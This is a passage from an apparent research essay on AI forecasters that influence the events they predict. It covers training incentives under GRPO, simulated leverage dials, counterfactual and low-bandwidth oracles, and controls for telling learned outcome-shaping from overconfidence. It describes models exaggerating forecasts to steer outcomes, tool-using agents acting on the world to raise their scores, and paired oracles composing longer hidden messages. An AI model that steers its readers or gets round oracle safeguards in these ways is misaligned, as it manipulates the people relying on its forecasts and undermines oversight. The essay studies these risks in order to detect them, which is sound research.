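| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0 | +0.08 | +0.08 |
| 0.7 | 0.64 | −0.12 | +0.16 | +0.04 |
| 0.8 | 0.68 | −0.24 | +0.24 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.72 | −0.36 | +0.32 | −0.04 |

An honest model starts by reporting 0.6, where only the influence pull acts, and drifts up to 0.8, the score-maximising report from the previous section. It only has to repeat whatever scored well to get there, and doesn't need to represent the trade-off between error and uncertainty.

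The log score splits in the same way, into (q − p)/(p(1 − p)) for accuracy and α ln(p/(1 − p)) for influence.

A model that follows this slope does not always end at the best report. With the same baseline and α = 0.75, the two pulls balance at p = 0.45, but this balance is unstable. The sum of the pulls is positive above 0.45, so the report rises to 1, the best answer, but a report that starts below 0.45 falls to 0. A model that starts by underestimating the event at 0.4 will therefore learn to report 0%, for an expected score of −0.15, although reporting 100% would score −0.10. So at high leverage, early forecasting errors can determine which way a model pushes events.

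At low leverage, noise in the scores makes the benefit of exaggerating hard to learn. With α = 0.1 and a baseline of 0.6, the best report scores about 0.0001 higher on average than the honest one, while luck in the outcome shifts a single score by about 0.1. A trainer comparing these two reports would need about 1.4 million attempts at each before the difference matched its standard error. At α = 0.4, about 1,400 attempts at each are enough. Afifi and colleagues' training run contained roughly 17,000 attempts, spread over more than 2,000 questions. A model can pool what it learns across questions, so it may pick up a general habit of exaggeration sooner than these figures suggest. Even so, a training run of ordinary size could easily fail to produce the exaggeration that theory predicts at α = 0.1.

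### One real outcome for several attempts

Most of the systems above train with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which scores each attempt at a question relative to the average of all attempts at it, so that only above-average attempts become more likely. Developers subtract the average to reduce noise, but on live questions this would have a side effect, because all the attempts share one outcome. Whether Dallas reaches 84°F is the same for every attempt, and FutureWorld compares all four attempts with the same z.

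Take two attempts, with reports p₁ and p₂. The difference between their Brier scores is

(p₁ − p₂)(2z − p₁ − p₂)

If both reports are close to some value p, this averages 2(q − p)(p₁ − p₂), which leaves only the pull toward accuracy. A report that makes the event more predictable raises every score in the group by about the same amount, so subtracting the group's average removes that gain. In effect, GRPO applies the zero-sum score that Hudson proposed for competing forecasters.

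This derivation is new. It assumes that the event responds to the average of the group's reports, or to one of them picked at random for publication, and it holds only to first order, when the reports are close together. With K attempts and an average report m, a term of 2α(p − m)/K remains. This term pushes reports slightly further from their average in both directions, so it favours neither outcome.

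A general theorem in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) agrees with the result. For rewards that depend on the whole group of attempts, such as bonuses for varied answers, Gao and colleagues prove that GRPO credits an attempt with its own reward minus 1/(K − 1) times its total effect on the others' rewards. On the linear dial, one report's influence adds (α/K)(2p − 1) to the slope of its own reward and the same amount for each of the K − 1 other attempts, so the two contributions cancel exactly. When they trained a 9-billion-parameter model on small problems with known solutions, all 12 runs ended within 0.018 of the predicted answer probabilities. They did not test forecasts that affect their own outcomes.

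Whether the influence pull cancels depends on what the algorithm subtracts from each attempt's score. Some algorithms subtract a learned estimate of the expected score, which one attempt's luck or influence cannot change. The pull then remains, at 1/K of its full strength. Turtel and colleagues trained their best model with ReMax, an algorithm of this kind. Gao and colleagues also propose a correction, Team-GRPO, which credits each attempt with its effect on the whole group's reward. If Team-GRPO were used on live forecasts, it would restore the pull to full strength.

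The table shows where reports end up under each method when the baseline is 0.6. These values are also new calculations, and they assume that attempts at a question stay close together.

| Training method | α = 0 | α = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, outcome held fixed | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Group average subtracted, separate outcome for each attempt | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Group average subtracted, one shared outcome | 0.60 | 0.60 |
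| Learned estimate subtracted, one outcome shared by four attempts | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Group average subtracted and scores divided by their spread, one shared outcome | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The same answerer, scoring rule and leverage can therefore produce full outcome-shaping or none, depending on whether attempts share an outcome. A graded experiment needs a simulator that draws a separate outcome for each attempt. Otherwise, the curve will be nearly flat for a reason unrelated to the model. But separate outcomes also create an incentive that GRPO on real events would mostly remove, so the experiment's curve would overstate how much outcome-shaping a system like FutureWorld would learn from published forecasts.

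The protection covers only influence that travels through the reported number. An attempt might also act on the world, for example by posting a message that raises the chance of the event from 0.6 to 0.8. If it then reports 0.8, its expected score is −0.16. The other attempts don't account for the message and report 0.6, so they average −0.20 on the same outcome. GRPO reinforces the attempt that acted because its score is higher. An answerer in the strict sense has no such tools, and FutureWorld's agents can only search and read. But developers are already giving forecasting agents more tools, and training could reinforce this behavior in an agent that could write as well as read.

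### When extreme forecasts have nothing to do with influence

In the last row of the table, the report goes to 1 even without leverage because of how the original version of GRPO scales scores. It subtracts the group's average and then divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, so how far apart the scores are no longer matters. Higher reports score better if the event happens, and lower reports score better by the same standardised amount if it doesn't. An event with a chance of 0.6 therefore pushes the report up six times out of ten and down four times out of ten, by the same amount each time, and the report keeps rising.

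Bereket and Leskovec showed this in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025), using simulated questions in 20 categories, each with its own fixed chance of a "yes". The model's forecasts could not affect the answers. Under the original GRPO, its forecasts went to the lowest available value, 0.01, for every category with a chance below one half, and to the highest, 0.99, for every category above it. The average gap between forecasts and frequencies was 0.239 with the division and 0.002 without it. They found the same pattern when a 4-billion-parameter language model predicted the results of gene-editing experiments, where the gap was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it.

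Ye and colleagues show mathematically that, in large groups, the division trains the model toward a distorted probability, in which each outcome gets less weight the more widely scores vary when it occurs. Under their formula, a Brier-scored model that correctly reports 0.6 has a new target of 0.69. Once it reports 0.69, the target moves to 0.77.

Turtel and colleagues saw this happen on real questions. With the division, 39.3% of forecasts fell below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without it, 7.9% fell in those ranges. *Future-as-Label*, *AlphaBet* and Turtel and colleagues' later runs all leave the division out. Han and colleagues and Afifi and colleagues cite the original GRPO, which includes it, but calibration improved in both projects, so runaway overconfidence does not seem to have developed.

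The theory predicts reports near 0 and 1 from an answerer that uses its leverage, but here the same reports appear at α = 0, where the answerer has no leverage. A researcher who trained only at high leverage would count them as outcome-shaping. Subtracting the results of the α = 0 copy would not fix the measurement, because that copy already reports 0 or 1 and the other copies cannot go further. Drawing a separate outcome for each attempt helps here too, at least in large groups, because the standard deviation then no longer depends on a single outcome.

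### Routes that bypass the training update

A training method that gives a model no incentive to influence outcomes can still produce one that picks answers for their effects. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* points out that a short-sighted training goal does not guarantee a short-sighted model, and reports that many researchers expect any system able to predict the results of hard planning problems to do some planning of its own. The post offers no experiment to confirm this expectation.

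Forecasting does give a model a reason to start considering its influence, because an accurate public forecast of a bank run requires working out how depositors would react to each figure. In the bank example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate if published. Under plain supervised retraining, the model's starting forecast would determine which one it reached. If the depositors' response is smooth and no other forecast would be accurate, a model that starts at 50% moves down to 10% and one that starts at 70% moves up to 90%. A model that reasons through all three needs some rule besides accuracy for choosing among them, and it might have learned elsewhere to choose by expected score. It would then predictably shape the outcome, even though no update had ever rewarded doing so.

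Developers could also build a search for answers that score well by influencing the outcome. Turtel and colleagues sample seven answers and combine them, which does not favour any answer for its effect on the outcome. A developer might instead estimate how each of the seven would score once published and release the one with the best estimate. With a baseline of 0.6 and α = 0.4, this filter would rank 0.8 above 0.6, even if the model had no tendency to exaggerate.

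Choosing among finished models can have the same effect. Suppose a company tries out two models on separate groups of customers, an honest one that always reports the baseline and one that exaggerates. On the question just described, the exaggerating model earns the higher average score, so the company keeps it. If the company had tested both on the same events, the honest model would have scored higher. On a shared event, reporting 0.8 scores better on average than reporting 0.6 only if the event's chance is above 0.7, and at this leverage neither report can raise it above 0.68. FutureWorld compared nine saved versions of each model on the same 500 questions on the same day, which protects its comparison from this effect. Ye and colleagues choose among versions using events that have already resolved, so the versions' reports cannot influence the outcomes.

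Training could also teach a model to use its leverage if it credited early answers for later scores. In *AlphaBet*, the model forecasts one event on several dates, and a published early forecast could make the later ones easier. The algorithm rewards each forecast only for its own score, so an early forecast gets no credit for helping later ones. Ye and colleagues describe assigning credit across dates as future work, intended to teach the model to keep better notes. On live, public questions, the same change would reward early forecasts that steer the event.

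The remaining possibility is that a model trained on resolved questions could start using its leverage after deployment. One model might always report its best estimate of the baseline, while another reports whatever will score highest given its leverage. On resolved questions α is zero, so the two give identical answers and earn identical scores, and training on those questions cannot favour the honest one. Which one a developer gets depends on what the model learned before and what its architecture makes easy to learn. A model rewarded for results in games, coding or negotiation for much of its training might carry the habit of pursuing results into forecasting, though none of the forecasting papers above tests for this. The difference would show only after release, when the questions are live and people read the answers. *Future-as-Label* notes that feedback loops at that stage are "under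 active exploration" but does not evaluate them.

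## How can leverage be raised step by step?

The weighted coin is the simplest way to set leverage. Researchers can also change how strongly the report affects a simulated world, how often anyone reads the report, how much information one answer can contain, how readily readers react to it, or what the answerer is allowed to do besides answering. Each of these methods also changes something other than leverage, which can distort the dose-response curve.

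### Twenty-six companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke used their simulated companies to test a design they call the *counterfactual oracle*. Usually, this oracle answers and shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer. Occasionally, an automatic system hides the answer from everyone, waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. They call this an *erasure*. Because only unread answers can earn a reward, the oracle gains nothing by influencing its readers, and its best answer is what it expects to happen if nobody sees a prediction.

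In one experiment, a small neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units learned to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody sees the prediction, the companies earn 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. If investors and customers do see it, a company earns 70% of that profit plus 60% of the prediction. The network trained only on erased episodes, in which nobody saw the prediction.

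The network's error fell to zero on unread predictions but not on published ones. For the company that would have earned 6 without publication, it keeps predicting 6 even though publication raises the profit to 7.8, because no feedback moves it towards the fixed point of 10.5. Across all 26 companies, a perfectly trained network would have a mean squared error of about 19 on its published predictions (a new calculation).

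Training on published predictions would not have made this a test of outcome-shaping, because profit here has no random component. A prediction at the fixed point already earns a perfect score, so the network has no uncertainty to reduce by steering the outcome. A graded experiment needs outcomes that remain partly random.

### How strongly the world follows the report

An experimenter can adjust the leverage by replacing the 60% with a variable, s, and keeping the 70% fixed. For the company with an old profit of 6, the accurate public prediction is then 4.2/(1 − s).

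| Strength s | Profit if the oracle predicts 6 | Accurate public prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| 0.3 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.6 | 7.8 | 10.5 |
| 0.9 | 9.6 | 42 |
| 0.99 | 10.1 | 420 |
| 1 | 10.2 | none |

The accurate prediction grows without limit as s nears 100%. At 100%, no prediction is accurate, because the company always earns 4.2 more than the oracle predicts. The survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes a 1950s theorem by Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon. It shows that an accurate public prediction exists whenever the outcome lies within fixed limits and responds continuously to the prediction. Probabilities meet the first condition, but these profits don't, because they have no upper limit.

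Retraining also takes more rounds to converge as s rises. Suppose a developer starts with a prediction of 6 and keeps replacing it with the profit it produced. At s = 0.6, the first four predictions are 6, 7.8, 8.9 and 9.5, and five rounds remove nine-tenths of the original error. At s = 0.9, the same improvement takes 22 rounds. So if every copy received the same amount of training, the copies at high s would be further from their fixed points for reasons unrelated to steering.

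So varying s is a poor way to measure outcome-shaping. An honest oracle that accounted for its readers' reactions would predict 10.5 at one level of s and 420 at another, so its predictions would rise steeply even without any steering. Even at s = 0, where the content of the prediction has no effect, publishing it cuts the profit from 6 to 4.2. An experimenter who compared read with unread answers would count this cut as leverage, although the oracle has no control over it.

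The linear dial, q = (1 − α)b + αp, avoids both problems because its weights add up to one. Lee and Zrnic (2026) study the same kind of mixture in *Partially Performative Prediction*, but with the notation reversed, so their α is the share of the data that does *not* respond to the model. They simulated credit scoring with data on 30,000 people, some of whom adjust their finances to look more creditworthy. In four settings, the unresponsive share began at 100% and shrank at different speeds, so leverage rose from zero during each run. In a fifth setting, leverage stayed at zero.

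Lee and Zrnic's results depended on whether the part of the world that didn't respond to predictions changed over time. When it changed at random from round to round, retrained models kept closer to the best available accuracy if leverage rose quickly. When it stayed fixed, they did best with no leverage. Lee and Zrnic measured how well retraining tracked a moving target, not steering, but a graded experiment has to allow for the same effect, because if baselines drift during training, changing α also changes how hard the forecasting is.

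Even with steady baselines, raising α on the linear dial changes more than the incentive to steer. It also weakens the pull towards accuracy, because more of any misreport comes true. For a report 0.1 away from the baseline, that pull falls from 0.2 at α = 0 to 0.05 at α = 0.75. A copy trained at high leverage may therefore forecast badly only because training corrects its mistakes less strongly. Subtracting the errors of the copy trained at α = 0 would not remove this difference.

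### How often anyone reads the answer

Armstrong and O'Rourke reward only unread answers, whereas a public forecasting contest scores answers that everyone can read. Researchers can mix the two in any proportion. Let λ be the share of scored episodes in which people read the answer, and let a be the leverage in those episodes. In the other scored episodes, the event keeps its baseline probability b.

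For a yes/no question, the expected score is q times the score if the event happens, plus 1 − q times the score if it doesn't. This is linear in q, so an answerer that can't tell the two kinds of episode apart faces the same expected score as it would with one averaged outcome probability:

(1 − λ)b + λ[(1 − a)b + ap] = (1 − λa)b + λap

This is the linear dial again, with α = λa. If people read a quarter of the answers (λ = 0.25) and a = 0.8, the effective leverage α is 0.2. With a baseline of 0.6, the best report under the Brier score is about 0.63 in every episode. When people read that report, it raises the chance of the event only from 0.60 to about 0.63.

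The dilution disappears if the answerer can tell when people will read its answer. It then does best to report 0.6 in the unread episodes and 1 in the read ones, where the chance of the event rises to 0.92. Averaging over all episodes would hide most of this distortion, because three-quarters of the reports would be honest.

Cues are easy to leave in by accident. A developer who mixes resolved questions with live ones has set λ between 0 and 1, but a date in a question may reveal whether it is live. The product rule provides a way to check for cues. Training with λ = 1 and a = 0.2 should produce the same reports as training with λ = 0.25 and a = 0.8, because the chance of the event given any report is the same on average. If the results differ by more than chance, the model has probably found a cue, or publication has some effect of its own, like the 70% in the company example.

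The choice of score also matters more once people read some of the scored answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke write proper scores in a general form whose simplest example, for a yes/no question, is 2pz − p². This is the Brier score plus z², which is the bonus point described earlier. They can ignore the extra term because the oracle has no influence over outcomes when its answers go unread. When λ is above zero, the oracle does have influence, and the term rewards it for making the event more likely.

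Hiding the answer may not remove all influence either. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle the same question after the first one's answer is erased, because the first oracle's prediction might account for the effects of the second one's answer. In an experiment with several copies of one model, the "unread" episodes could therefore still have some leverage.

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) represents the counterfactual oracle with two copies of the world. The answer changes the actual world, but the reward depends only on the copy in which nobody read it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes an oracle that makes this separation in its own planning, by choosing the answer that would best predict a world in which people see a blank screen. Nobody has to hide a real answer, but the system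 never observes how people act without one. It may have to infer this from occasions when they read an answer to an unrelated question. This version sets λ to zero only to the extent that this inference is correct.

### How much an answer can say

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, can choose only from a short list of answers that its designers believe to be safe. People read the answers it is rewarded for. In the strictest version, it can say only yes or no. Researchers could raise its leverage in steps by allowing two answers at first, then a percentage, a sentence and a page.

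A short answer can still have a lot of leverage. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) models cases such as insolvency, in which both the prediction and the outcome are yes or no. Each firm has one probability of insolvency if the prediction is "yes" and another if it is "no". If those probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, a one-bit prediction nearly determines whether the firm becomes insolvent.

Armstrong and O'Rourke recognise this problem and recommend questions they call *top answer preserving*, where publishing the answer does not change which answer is best. Suppose an oracle must name the better of two stocks, which would rise 4% and 3% if it named neither. If naming a stock adds half a percentage point to its rise, the first is still the only right answer. If naming it adds two points, whichever stock the oracle names will rise more, so an answer of the same length now determines which stock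 wins.

Restricting the format also changes what an honest report looks like. An answerer that believes 60% but may report only 0 or 1 has to report 1, which looks like exaggeration. If it can report only in steps of ten percentage points, small distortions vanish and larger ones appear suddenly. In a new calculation for a baseline of 0.6 under the Brier score, the best available report stays at 0.6 until α = 0.25, then jumps to 0.7. Without the restriction, the best report rises smoothly and passes through 0.65 at α = 0.25.

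Several short answers can also combine into a longer message. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, messages of up to 5 bits are safe, but a question needs 10 bits, so the users ask two oracles for half the answer each. If neither oracle can be rewarded until both halves have arrived, the pair can compose any of 1,024 messages, including a dangerous one. A whole-number percentage carries up to 6.7 bits, so a model that gives percentages for a hundred related questions before any of them resolves can send a much longer message than a single answer allows.

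### How readily the readers react

Researchers can simulate the readers and vary how strongly they react, instead of setting α directly. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) does this with simulated borrowers, who change features such as their number of open credit lines to lower their predicted chance of default. It tests several strengths of response, written ε. *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation* (2026) uses strengths of 1, 10, 60 and 100 in a similar setting, and reports that gradient descent converges more slowly as the strength rises.

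These values measure how far the data shift when the model's parameters change, so an ε of 100 does not correspond to any particular change in the probability of an event. The same reaction from readers can give an answerer very different amounts of leverage. Suppose a bank suffers a run if customers withdraw more than 30% of deposits. If withdrawals without a forecast are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0% and 40%, the chance of a run is 25%. A forecast of certain disaster that makes customers withdraw another 10% of deposits raises the chance to 50%. If withdrawals without a forecast instead range from 20% to 40%, the same reaction raises the chance from 50% to 100%, an increase twice as large.

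Leverage also depends on when and in which direction people respond. In *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (2020), some groups react slowly, so a forecast can have little leverage over a question that resolves next week and a lot over one that resolves next year. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) simulates a school programme in which students with a low predicted chance of success are more likely to get support. More responsive teachers would make these low predictions less likely to come true, so increasing their responsiveness makes α more negative. Setting α separately for each question also misses any effect a forecast may have on other questions, as when a forecast of light traffic on one road draws drivers away from the next.

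The rule that the simulated readers follow can create a jump. The usual model in economics assumes that every reader is perfectly rational and reacts in the same way. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report the criticism that this model produces sharp jumps in behaviour that real populations often don't show. If all depositors withdraw their money once the forecast passes 50%, a sudden change in the answerer's reports may come from the depositors' rule.

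Competition between forecasters is another way to adjust the response. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, consider a market in which each person picks one of C firms at random, so a change in one firm's predictions affects a given person with probability 1/C. By the same calculation as for λ, a firm that would have leverage a as a monopolist has leverage a/C. If the firms collude, they regain the lost influence because their power adds up. Copies of one answerer might come close to this without any agreement, by giving all their readers the same forecast.

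### What the answerer can do besides answer

The last way to raise leverage is to expand what the answerer may do. Researchers could begin by allowing only a probability, then add a written explanation, then let the system choose when to publish, and finally let it send messages or place trades. Everitt and colleagues consider it a safety advantage that question-answering systems neither affect the world directly nor plan over the long term. A system that can send messages or place trades does affect the world directly, and if it can do so repeatedly before a question resolves, it also has a reason to plan.

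These steps can't be evenly spaced by design, because nobody can say in advance whether letting the AI answer with a paragraph instead of a number adds more leverage than then giving it an email account. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's formal model, a single extra possible output can be enough to turn a harmless oracle into a free one.

Each step also requires more skill. A weak model might gain nothing from permission to write an explanation because it can't persuade anyone, so its flat curve would be weak evidence of whether it would steer if it could. A step may also change which kinds of steering training rewards. When attempts share an outcome, GRPO mostly cancels the reward for steering through forecasts but not through messages, so adding a messaging tool would raise both the model's leverage and the share of that leverage that training rewards.

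### A common unit

To compare these dials, researchers need a measure of influence that doesn't depend on how they produced it. A natural choice is the outcome's highest probability under any permitted answer or action, minus its lowest. On the linear dial, a report of 1 gives (1 − α)b + α and a report of 0 gives (1 − α)b, so the difference is α. It is 0.25 and 0.5 in the two bank examples, and 0.8 for the firm with a one-bit prediction.

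This measure is close to *performative power*, which Hardt and colleagues proposed for competition regulators who want to know how far a digital platform can steer its users. Each action open to the platform would cause some average change across the population, compared with how things are now, and performative power is the largest of these averages. Allowing another action can never reduce it, and the same is true of the unit proposed here.

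The two differ in their starting point and in their averaging. Performative power measures the distance from the present state, which on the linear dial depends on the baseline. With b = 0.6 and α = 0.4, the answerer can lower the chance of the event by 0.24 or raise it by 0.16, so its power over that question is 0.24, although the whole range is 0.4. Average power over many questions also depends on whether the answerer can tailor its report to each one. If the baselines are spread evenly between 0 and 1, average power is 0.75α with tailoring and 0.5α if every question must get the same report. These figures are new calculations, but they are consistent with a result from Hardt and colleagues, who prove that in their model of strategic users, a firm's power is greatest when it can fully personalise its decisions.

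Hardt and colleagues also prove that steering can reduce a firm's average loss by at most 4LP compared with ordinary supervised learning, where P is the firm's performative power and L is how sharply the loss can change with the data. A firm with no power therefore gains nothing by steering. At low leverage, the limit is too loose to predict much. For the Brier score on yes/no questions, L is 1. With b = 0.6 and α = 0.1, P is 0.06, so the limit is 4 × 0.06 = 0.24. That equals the honest forecaster's entire penalty, while the actual gain from steering is about 0.0001.

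The largest change an answer can make to the probability doesn't determine the incentive either. Take a linear dial with b = 0.5 and α = 0.4, where the answerer can move the probability anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. Under the Brier score its best report is still 0.5, so it has no reason to steer. Suppose instead that readers react only to whether the report is above or below 0.5, and the probability is 0.3 after a low report and 0.7 after a high one. The range is the same, but reporting 0.3 or 0.7 now scores −0.21, better than the −0.25 from the honest report of 0.5 on the linear dial. Researchers should therefore publish how the outcome probability varies across all possible answers, as well as the maximum change.

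When the model reports only a probability, researchers can find its maximum leverage by trying every possible report in the simulator. When it can write free text or use tools, they can't try every action, but the effect of any one action gives a lower bound, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out for performative power. The true leverage may be higher than the value on the axis if the model finds a message that the researchers missed.

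### Why begin in a simulated world?

Outside a simulator, researchers can rarely set leverage. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, write that the strength of predictions' effects on outcomes "is not a parameter we can influence as machine learning practitioners". Even measuring it is hard. If a lender's model always gives the same score to people with the same finances, the records may not show whether a borrower defaulted because of those finances or because a bad score led to a high interest rate. Adding random variation to the scores would separate the two causes, but the lender would then be setting interest rates partly by chance, which Mendler-Dünner and colleagues say regulation does not currently allow.

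A simulator is a better place for a graded experiment than the real world, where the higher settings would train a system to influence real people. In a simulator, nobody loses their savings if the system falsely forecasts a bank run. The researchers also know every baseline, can replay the same month with a different report, and can give each attempt its own outcome.

Simulations have to make up how people respond to predictions. Some studies start from real records to limit how much they invent. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues took people's characteristics from census data and wrote their own rule for how predictions change the outcome, and the simulated school programme likewise starts from data on real students. This gives the model realistic evidence to forecast from, but the reactions still follow a formula. Real depositors may learn to distrust a forecaster that repeatedly raises false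 alarms, or check its figures against a rival's, and either would lower its leverage as training went on. A fixed rule doesn't adapt in this way, so a model can exploit it for as long as training lasts. A capable model might also recognise the simulator and treat steering as a legitimate move in a game, in which case its curve would be weaker evidence of how it would answer people.

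## How can learned outcome-shaping be told from influence that merely happens?

Outcomes can move with leverage even if an answerer has learned nothing about its influence. For example, a model might overestimate the chance of a bank run by 0.02 at every level of leverage. On the linear dial, this error raises the chance of a run by 0.02α, where α is the leverage, so the increase is 0.002 at a leverage of 0.1 and 0.015 at 0.75. A graph of outcomes against leverage would therefore show a smooth dose-response curve.

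Extreme reports are also ambiguous. With b = 0.6 and α = 0.4, the best-scoring report is 0.80, but a merely overconfident model might report the same. Subtracting the results of the copy trained at α = 0 would not distinguish these cases, because overconfidence can grow as leverage weakens the incentive to be accurate.

### Training at one level and testing at another

In a *crossed design*, researchers train one copy of the model at each level of leverage, then test every copy at every level. During testing, the simulator still applies each report's effect, but researchers no longer update the copy. Six levels give 36 combinations from six training runs. The table shows part of the grid, with made-up reports for a question with a baseline of 0.6.

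| Leverage in training | Report | Outcome probability, tested at 0 | Tested at 0.2 | Tested at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.600 | 0.604 | 0.608 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.600 | 0.610 | 0.620 |
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.600 | 0.640 | 0.680 |

The report is the same across a row, so the outcome changes only because the test leverage does. Comparing entries within a column shows the effect of training, which changed the report while the test leverage stayed the same. At a test leverage of 0.4, the copy that trained without leverage raises the chance of the event from 0.600 to 0.608, which is passive influence. The copy that trained at 0.4 raises it to 0.680, and the additional 0.072 is the learned part.

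That figure depends on the test level. The outcomes for the same two copies differ by 0.036 at a test leverage of 0.2 and are identical at 0, although the copies' reports are just as far apart. Researchers who plot outcomes should therefore use one test level for the whole curve. If they test each copy only at the level where it trained, they see only the diagonal of the grid, where the two causes can't be separated.

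The logic resembles the definition of agency in *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), where an agent is a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects. Kenton and colleagues propose such adaptation as a test for goal-directed influence. A thermostat fails the test because it would go on as before if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. The thermostat together with its designers passes, since the designers would have built it differently had they known the heater would cool the room. Kenton and colleagues conclude that most models trained by reinforcement learning also fail on their own, because the finished model is frozen and only the training process adapts.

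The crossed design can therefore show that training selected reports for their effect, but not that the finished copy considers the effect when it answers. To test for this, researchers could train one more copy on a mixture of levels and state the leverage in each question. If this copy reports 0.62 when the stated leverage is 0 and 0.80 when it is 0.4, it adjusts its reports without retraining. The researchers could then state a false leverage in some test questions. If the reports follow the stated figure instead of the true one, they depend on what the copy has read about its influence, not on another cue that happened to go with high leverage.

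*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) criticises Kenton and colleagues' method as theoretical rather than practical. Their algorithm relies on a distinction between ordinary variables and the "mechanisms" that govern them, but they don't define that distinction. As a result, the algorithm can find an agent in one description of a system and none in an equivalent one. The criticism has less force in a simulator, where α is a number that the researchers set before training. But the result still depends on whether they count the model alone or the model with its training as the system.

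### Reversing the effect

The learned part of 0.072 includes every effect that training at 0.4 had on the reports, and some of it may be extra overconfidence. A *sign-reversal control* helps to separate overconfidence from learned outcome-shaping. The researchers train another copy with α = −0.4, so that higher reports make the event less likely. The linear dial becomes q = 1.4b − 0.4p, so reporting the baseline is still accurate and still doesn't change the event's probability.

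For b = 0.6, the formula for the best report under the Brier score now gives 0.5 + 1.4 × 0.1/1.8, or about 0.58. Reporting slightly too low pushes the chance of the event up to about 0.61, which makes the event more predictable. The 0.533 given earlier for the same α came from Tsoy and colleagues' model, in which negative leverage also shifts the accurate forecast. Overconfidence alone gives no reason to expect this change in direction.

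| Answerer | Report at α = 0.4 | Outcome probability | Report at α = −0.4 | Outcome probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Ideal score-maximiser | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Overconfident | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.52 |

The score-maximiser makes the event more certain whether or not its influence is reversed. The overconfident answerer makes the event less certain when its influence is reversed, and its expected Brier score falls to −0.33, compared with −0.24 for honest answers.

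This control is much better at detecting overconfidence than at confirming outcome-shaping. At α = −0.4, the best report gains only 0.0009 over the honest one, compared with 0.0080 at α = 0.4, so a copy could easily fail to learn the difference between 0.58 and 0.60. Reversal also restricts which questions can be used, because at α = −0.4 the formula yields valid probabilities for every possible report only if b lies between about 0.29 and 0.71. Oesterheld and colleagues left negative values of α out of their simulations because whether such a model is valid depends on its fixed point.

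Reversing the sign of α also changes the pull towards accuracy. For a report that is 0.1 too high, this pull is 0.12 at α = 0.4 and 0.28 at α = −0.4. If some unrelated bias in training pushed every report up with a constant force of 0.06, and accuracy were the only other pull, reports would settle 0.05 above the baseline at α = 0.4 and 0.02 above it at α = −0.4. The overshoot would shrink when the sign was reversed, even though nothing in training had rewarded influence.

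Training a twin at the same leverage as the ordinary copy can remove this confusion. All the twin's attempts at a question share one outcome, which under group-average training cancels the reward for influence and leaves the pull towards accuracy unchanged. With the same bias of 0.06 at α = 0.4, the ordinary copy's reports would settle at 0.95 and the twin's at about 0.65 (a new calculation). The reward for influence causes this gap of 0.30, and it also amplifies the bias. Sharing outcomes changes the noise in the scores, so both copies need to train until their reports stop drifting.

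Another control changes which outcome earns a bonus point. Kenton and colleagues test whether a system values a variable for its own sake. They change how the variable depends on its causes, cut off everything the variable affects, and check whether the system's decisions still change. The change must also disappear when the decisions have no effect. Here the variable is the score, and the bonus changes how it depends on the outcome. Without leverage, the best report is 0.60 whichever outcome earns the bonus. At α = 0.2, the best report is 0.80 if the bonus goes with the event happening and 0.47 if it goes with the event not happening. Overconfidence would not move the report to the other side of 0.5 when the bonus switches outcomes. But the bonus also raises the gain from misreporting, from 0.0007 to between 0.01 and 0.02. Passing this test therefore shows that a model can learn to steer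 when the gain is this large, but it might not learn to do so under the plain score.

Even a clear result on one question could be chance. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues that intention is hard to be sure of but has a recognisable statistical signature, in which a system reliably brings about an outcome that behaviour not aimed at it would almost never produce. To test for this, researchers could state a sign and a bonus in each question, chosen so that overconfidence and steering often point in opposite directions. Errors in random directions would favour the score on all 20 questions about once in a million trials. One model's errors are seldom independent, though, so the real odds would be less extreme.

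### What to measure

The shift in reports is the easiest response to record, and the test level doesn't inflate it. Its main weakness is that it can't grow any further once reports reach 0 or 1, even if more leverage gives those reports more effect on the outcome.

The shift in outcomes is closer to what people care about, since depositors lose money from bank runs, not from misreported percentages. For a numerical report, the simulator can compute q exactly, so researchers don't have to estimate it from individual wins and losses. The weakness of measuring the shift is that it includes a factor of α, so a trivial bias looks serious at high leverage and a strong habit of steering looks harmless at low leverage.

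Both measures can miss steering that leaves the forecast accurate. Oesterheld and colleagues' scoring rule for two outcomes can bring the best report as close to accurate as desired, but it still favours either the highest or the lowest of several fixed points. An answerer trained on it could pick the fixed point where it scores best and show almost no error.

To detect learned outcome-shaping, researchers can build questions with several fixed points and record which one each copy ends at. Suppose that forecasts of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 would each be accurate if reported, and that honest retraining moves any report below 0.6 to 0.3 and any report above it to 0.9. An honest copy that starts at 0.4 ends at 0.3, with an expected Brier score of −0.21. If a copy that starts there ends at 0.9 instead, it probably moved because the expected score is higher, at −0.09. Early noise could also have carried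 it past 0.6, so the experiment needs many repetitions. A copy that stays at 0.3 may just never have produced a report near 0.9.

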